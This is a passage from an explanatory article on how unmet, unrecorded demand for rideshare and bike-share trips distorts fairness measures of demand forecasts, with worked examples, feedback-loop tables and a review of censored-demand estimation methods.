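Even when drivers do move, passengers may gain little. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) reports an experiment that offered drivers incentives to go to particular places. On some days a random half of drivers were eligible, and on others none were. Comparing eligible with ineligible drivers on the same days suggested that the incentive raised bookings by 39.7%, but comparing days with and without the incentive gave only 1.6%. Most of the apparent gain came from eligible drivers taking trips that others would have served anyway. The experiment was meant to check a statistical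 method, but it suggests that a low forecast may do passengers very little harm where cars are plentiful.

Service can also be unequal for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. The New York City Comptroller's *Riding Forward* found that in June and July 2023, Citi Bike stations at the edges of the bike-share system were more often empty or full, which disproportionately affected Black, Latino and low-income residents. The operator had also reduced how often it moved bikes, from over 100 moves per bike a year between 2014 and 2019 to 26 in 2022. Better forecasts for the outer neighbourhoods would help only if the operator moved bikes in response.

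An operator could test whether low forecasts reduce service by correcting the forecasts for all disadvantaged areas at once on randomly chosen days, then comparing waiting times and unserved requests across the whole city on days with and without the correction. The citywide comparison would also show whether sending extra cars to those areas worsened service elsewhere.

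## When recorded trips understate demand

Poor service also changes the data. If an area has too few cars, some people there can't travel, and their trips are missing from the "actual" figure in the percentage error. A forecast can then match every recorded trip and still predict far fewer trips than people wanted to take.

### Recorded and latent demand

Recorded demand is the number of trips people took, while latent demand is the number they would have taken had service been available. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction for shared bikes and scooters in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model*. The two are equal as long as vehicles never run out. When vehicles do run out, supply limits the number of trips recorded, and statisticians call the count censored. For example, 10 trips from an area with 10 cars means that at least 10 people wanted one.

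Some people missing from trip records looked for a vehicle, found none, and went elsewhere or gave up. *How does Bike Absence Influence Mode Shifts Among Dockless Bike-Sharing Users?* (2025), a study of Nanjing, notes that the bike-share system's data omit them. Others switch to a competitor or another mode of transport, as Hüttel, Peled and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Censored Mobility Demand through Censored Quantile Regression Neural Networks*. Still others stopped opening the app because cars rarely came. A ride-hailing operator can capture some of this missing demand by counting requests instead of completed trips, as DiDi does in its county forecasts, but neither count includes people who never open the app.

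### From recorded error to latent error

Let L be an area's latent demand and s the share of it that the records contain, so that recorded demand is s × L. The forecast is then s × L × (1 − PE), and the error as a share of latent demand is

Latent error = (L − forecast) ÷ L = 1 − s × (1 − PE)

Suppose a forecast matches recorded demand exactly in both groups, but the records contain 60% of latent demand in disadvantaged areas and 95% in advantaged ones. The forecast then falls short of latent demand by 40% in disadvantaged areas and 5% in advantaged ones. The MPE gap between the groups is zero when measured against recorded demand, but 35 percentage points when measured against latent demand. The table compares this forecast with two others, per 100 latent trips in each group.

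| Forecast (disadvantaged, advantaged) | Gap against recorded trips | Gap against latent demand |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 95 (matches the records) | 0 | +0.35 |
| 72 and 95 | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| 100 and 100 (matches latent demand) | −0.61 | 0 |

The last forecast looks heavily biased in favour of the disadvantaged areas when judged by the usual MPE gap, although it exactly matches the number of trips people wanted to make. A fairness penalty or scaling factor based on recorded trips would push it back towards 60 and 95.

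If the records capture the same share s of demand in both groups, the latent gap is s times the recorded gap. It is smaller but has the same sign, so the sign can differ only if the records undercount the two groups unequally.

For group averages, the formula holds if s is the same in every area of a group, or at least unrelated to the PE. A further problem is that the MPE leaves out hours with no recorded trips. In some of those hours, several people wanted a ride and no car came, so the MPE excludes the most complete failures of service.

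### How forecasts and records can pull each other down

The undercount can grow if the operator uses each round of records to set the next round of supply. Suppose latent demand in an area is 80 or 120 trips with equal chance, and the operator starts with 100 cars, which matches average demand. The records show 80 trips on low-demand days but only 100 on high-demand days, because the cars run out. The recorded average is 90, so the operator sends 90 cars in the next round, and the recorded average falls to 85.

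| Round | Forecast and cars sent | Average recorded trips | Pooled error against recorded trips | Pooled error against latent demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | −11% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | −6% | +10% |
| 3 | 85 | 82.5 | −3% | +15% |
| 4 | 82.5 | 81.25 | −2% | +17.5% |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 0% | +20% |

From the second round on, every forecast equals the average of the latest records. The forecasts start out equal to latent demand and become steadily less accurate, even though their error measured against the records, which starts out too high, steadily shrinks.

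The decline stops at 80 only because demand never drops below that. If demand were 0 or 200, supply would halve every round. Quiet areas are especially vulnerable to this decline because their demand varies more relative to its average. With Poisson demand and a correct starting supply, the first round cuts the number of cars by 27% in an area that averages 2 trips and by 6% in one that averages 50. An operator can therefore create a difference in service between quiet and busy areas by following the same rule everywhere.

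Inventory researchers call this the spiral-down effect. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) gives an example in which a standard forecasting method keeps lowering the stock level after items sell out, and lost sales accumulate. It also calls the example unrealistic, because any inventory manager would overrule such forecasts. People are less likely to overrule them when software repositions cars every few minutes across hundreds of areas.

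A modest surplus of cars can prevent the spiral. If the operator in the example always sends 20% more cars than the last recorded average, supply rises from 100 to 108, then to 112.8, and eventually approaches 120, where the records capture all demand. Whether the loop does harm in practice therefore depends on how large a surplus the operator keeps and whether disadvantaged areas get the same surplus as others.

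In *Prejudiced Futures?*, Bagattini and Shao (2025) raise the same concern about forecasts of electricity use and medical need. Poor households may use little electricity because they can't afford it, and a model trained on their past use may underpredict what they need. Decisions based on that forecast then shape the next set of data. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how strong this feedback loop is.

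### Bike stations in rich and poor neighbourhoods

*Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* applies the argument to expanding bike-sharing. In Manhattan, the richest fifth of neighbourhoods had 22.8 Citi Bike stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth had 6.3. The paper argues that low ridership in poor areas may reflect fares people can't afford, less use of the technology and a lack of nearby stations, so planners shouldn't interpret it as weak demand. If they use forecasts trained on that ridership to choose station sites, they will build elsewhere, and the next forecasts will again show little demand in poor areas.

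The station counts are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't measure how many trips are missing. Part of the difference in counts may come from business districts, where many stations serve commuters who live elsewhere.

The study's network, FairGIN, forecasts hourly trips at new stations, which have no trip history. To train it for this, the researchers hide the records of a random 15% of existing stations in each pass through the training data. FairGIN has to predict demand at those stations from their surroundings, such as nearby shops, roads and taxi traffic, and from the visible records of similar stations. A fairness penalty increases the loss when forecast trips per resident differ between areas above and below the city's median income, so the target is demand parity.

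The researchers tested FairGIN on 312 new stations in New York and 61 in Seattle. The table compares FairGIN with KITS, the most accurate of the nine rival methods, and FairST, the one with the smallest fairness gap. The gaps are absolute values.

| Network | MAE, New York | Region-based gap, New York | MAE, Seattle | Region-based gap, Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITS | 2.65 | 2.02 | 2.19 | 1.71 |
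| FairST | 3.73 | 1.71 | 3.06 | 1.38 |
| FairGIN | 2.23 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 0.93 |

FairGIN's gap in New York was 1.93 without its fairness penalty, so the penalty accounts for much of the improvement. The penalty's effect on accuracy is unclear, because one passage of the study reports that removing it raised the MAE by 2.2%, while another reports that adding it raised the MAE by the same amount.

These results don't test the argument about latent demand, because the MAE compares forecasts with recorded trips, which are misleading according to the study. A model that recovered the missing trips should have a higher MAE in underserved areas. The smaller gap shows only that forecasts per resident became more equal.

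The study also simulated the choice of sites. Ranking New York's candidates by forecast demand alone put 2 low-income sites in the top 10, although 52% of the candidates were in low-income areas. Adding the study's fixed bonus for low-income areas raised this to 6. The study presents the bonus as a way to find low-income sites with good demand, and reports that the low-income sites selected had an average forecast of 2.47 with the bonus and 1.84 without it. These averages can't both be right if both rankings use the same forecasts. A fixed bonus doesn't change the order among low-income sites, so the 4 sites it adds can't have higher forecasts than the 2 already selected, and adding them can't raise the average.

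### Estimating the missing trips

Estimating latent demand requires some information about when vehicles were available. The simplest correction divides the number of trips by the share of time when at least one vehicle was available. If people took 6 bikes in an hour and the station was empty for 20 minutes, the estimate is 6 ÷ ⅔, or 9. This assumes people kept arriving at the same rate while the station was empty, and that nobody walked to or from another station.

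*Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) builds the limit on recorded trips into the model. The analyst labels each period as censored or uncensored. In uncensored periods, the model fits best when its estimate is close to the recorded count. In censored periods, it fits best when it gives a high probability to demand at or above that count. It estimates demand in censored periods using patterns in the uncensored ones, such as how demand varies with the day of the week and the weather. The method needs correct labels and assumes that demand follows a bell curve around its expected value.

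Nobody has records of true demand to test such a model against, so Gammelli and colleagues treated recorded bike rentals in Copenhagen as true demand. They labelled each day on which an area ran out of bikes at any moment, then artificially reduced the rental counts for those days. When they halved the counts, the model's typical error in one area was 8.4 rentals a day, compared with 10.1 for an ordinary model and 9.0 for one that dropped the labelled days. When they left the counts unchanged, there was no simulated shortfall to correct for, and the correction made the estimates slightly worse, with an error of 8.7 against the ordinary model's 8.3.

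Hüttel and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a neural network that estimates several percentiles of demand directly, and *Mind the Gap* (2023) extended this approach to networks of charging stations for electric cars. Hüttel and colleagues also ran a harder test on 2.6 million trips in shared electric cars in Copenhagen. They deleted every trip by a random selection of the cars, so the count was too low every day. Their best model in this test gave a range meant to contain the true count 90% of the time. The range contained it 91% of the time when a tenth of the cars were missing, but only 41% of the time when four tenths were.

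This failure is a serious limitation for fairness work because a model has few or no uncensored periods to learn from in neighbourhoods where cars are nearly always scarce. Its estimates are therefore likely to be worst where the undercount is largest.

Yang and colleagues avoid the labels by using the time that vehicles stand idle. They turn the usual queue around, so that bikes wait for riders. If bikes disappear soon after people return them, demand must exceed the supply of returned bikes. When this is the case, a simple approximation is

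Latent demand per hour = bikes returned per hour + 1 ÷ average waiting time of a bike in hours

The method estimates 120 riders an hour when there are 100 returns an hour and the average wait is 3 minutes (0.05 hours). It assumes that riders and bikes each arrive independently at a constant rate during the hour. In simulations with 100 returning bikes and 155 riders an hour, the fuller version of the method was off by 1.8% on average, while the model of Gammelli and colleagues was off by 6.5%. The simulations followed the method's assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

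Yang and colleagues also calculated a stockout rate, 1 − s in the notation used here, for Citi Bike stations in Manhattan. During the morning peak, it was high in residential areas that included the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side, both wealthy. An analyst therefore can't assume that records miss more demand in poor areas. But the calculation covers only existing stations, so it doesn't measure demand from people who live too far from a station to try using it.

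### People who walk to the next area

Riders who find no vehicle often look for one nearby, which distorts the trip records in both areas. Suppose a disadvantaged area and its advantaged neighbour each have a latent demand of 20 trips. The first area has only 12 cars, and 5 of the 8 riders without one walk to the second area and take cars there. Recorded trips are then 12 in the first area and 25 in the second. Forecasts that match these records have an MPE gap of zero, but they are 40% below latent demand in the first area and 25% above it in the second, a gap of 0.65.

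*Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (Rodrigues, 2025) models how unmet demand moves to nearby locations, with some people giving up at each step. On data from four New York bike hubs with artificial shortages, a censored model that ignored this movement reconstructed past demand slightly less accurately than an ordinary model (an error of 4.20, against 4.02). Allowing for the movement cut the error to 2.98. The analyst has to know the supply at every location and either choose how far people will go or estimate it from the data.

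Providence, Rhode Island, required each scooter operator to have at least 5% of its trips in each of five regions. Operators often fell short, and city planners wanted to know whether the cause was too few scooters or too little demand. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (Paul, Flynn and Overney, 2023) presents a method, developed with the planners, for estimating demand by working out where riders probably started walking. By default, the method assumes that 70% of people will only take a scooter in their own 400-metre square and that nobody walks more than a kilometre.

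In simulations with scooters available some of the time, the method generally beat the simple correction for availability. But in isolated squares that never had a scooter, its typical error was as large as the true demand. Paul and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough data to estimate demand where operators have provided no vehicles, and their software leaves out squares with almost no availability. A fairness audit based on such estimates would have to list these squares separately, because leaving them out would make service look better than it is.

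### An MPE gap against estimated demand

An analyst who has an estimate of latent demand for each area and hour can use it in place of actual demand in the PE and average the results by group as before. The estimate has to come from a different model than the forecast, because if the operator used one model for both, every error would be zero by construction.

The reported gap should reflect the uncertainty in the demand estimates. Gammelli and colleagues' model, for example, gives a range of plausible values for each period. The analyst can draw a complete set of values many times, calculate the gap for each set and report the spread. A gap of +0.35 means little if equally plausible estimates put it anywhere between zero and +0.60.

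Some methods estimate the average rate at which people want rides instead of the exact number in each hour. Measuring percentage error against this rate also helps in quiet areas, because a forecast equal to the true rate has an error of zero however few trips there are, and hours without trips no longer drop out. However, the gap then measures only average bias and does not reflect how demand varied from hour to hour.

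Most public trip records don't show where idle cars were, so outside researchers often can't use any of these methods. They can still test how sensitive a result is. When forecasts match the records in both groups, the latent gap is simply the difference between the two values of s:

| Share recorded, disadvantaged | Share recorded, advantaged | Latent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 95% | +0.15 |
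| 60% | 95% | +0.35 |

In these cases, the gap reflects how well the operator served each group in the past, and the forecast adds no further error. Publishing the gap measured against recorded trips alongside the gap measured against latent demand would help readers tell a biased forecast from an accurate forecast of poor service.

### What counts as demand

Using an estimate instead of recorded trips also makes the result harder to check, because anyone can count trips but the estimate depends on a model. Rodrigues notes that observing true demand would require access to customers' intentions, so all the tests above either simulate demand or treat recorded trips as the truth. Two analysts with different assumptions about walking distance could calculate different gaps from the same trips, and an operator or a campaigner could pick the assumptions that suit them.

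The definition of demand is open to dispute, particularly over price. Suppose 100 people in an area would take a ride if it were free, 60 would at the current fare, and 57 of those 60 find a car. The records contain 95% of demand at the current fare but only 57% of demand at a fare of zero. Yang and colleagues' definition removes only the limits on supply, which implies the 95% figure. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* counts unaffordable fares among the reasons not to treat low ridership as low demand, which points towards the 57% figure. However, a higher forecast wouldn't help the 40 people who need a cheaper ride. If the operator sent 100 cars at the current fare, 40 would stand idle.

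Low use can also reflect preference, for example where most residents own cars. Treating it as unmet demand would draw vehicles away from people who want them.

An operator can test whether a shortage of cars is keeping recorded trips low by sending extra cars to randomly chosen areas for a while at unchanged fares. In the feedback example, 120 cars would be enough to meet all demand, and average recorded trips would rise from about 80 to 100. If recorded trips hardly change, a shortage of cars probably wasn't keeping them low. The trial would have to last long enough for people who had given up on the service to notice that it had improved, which could take months.
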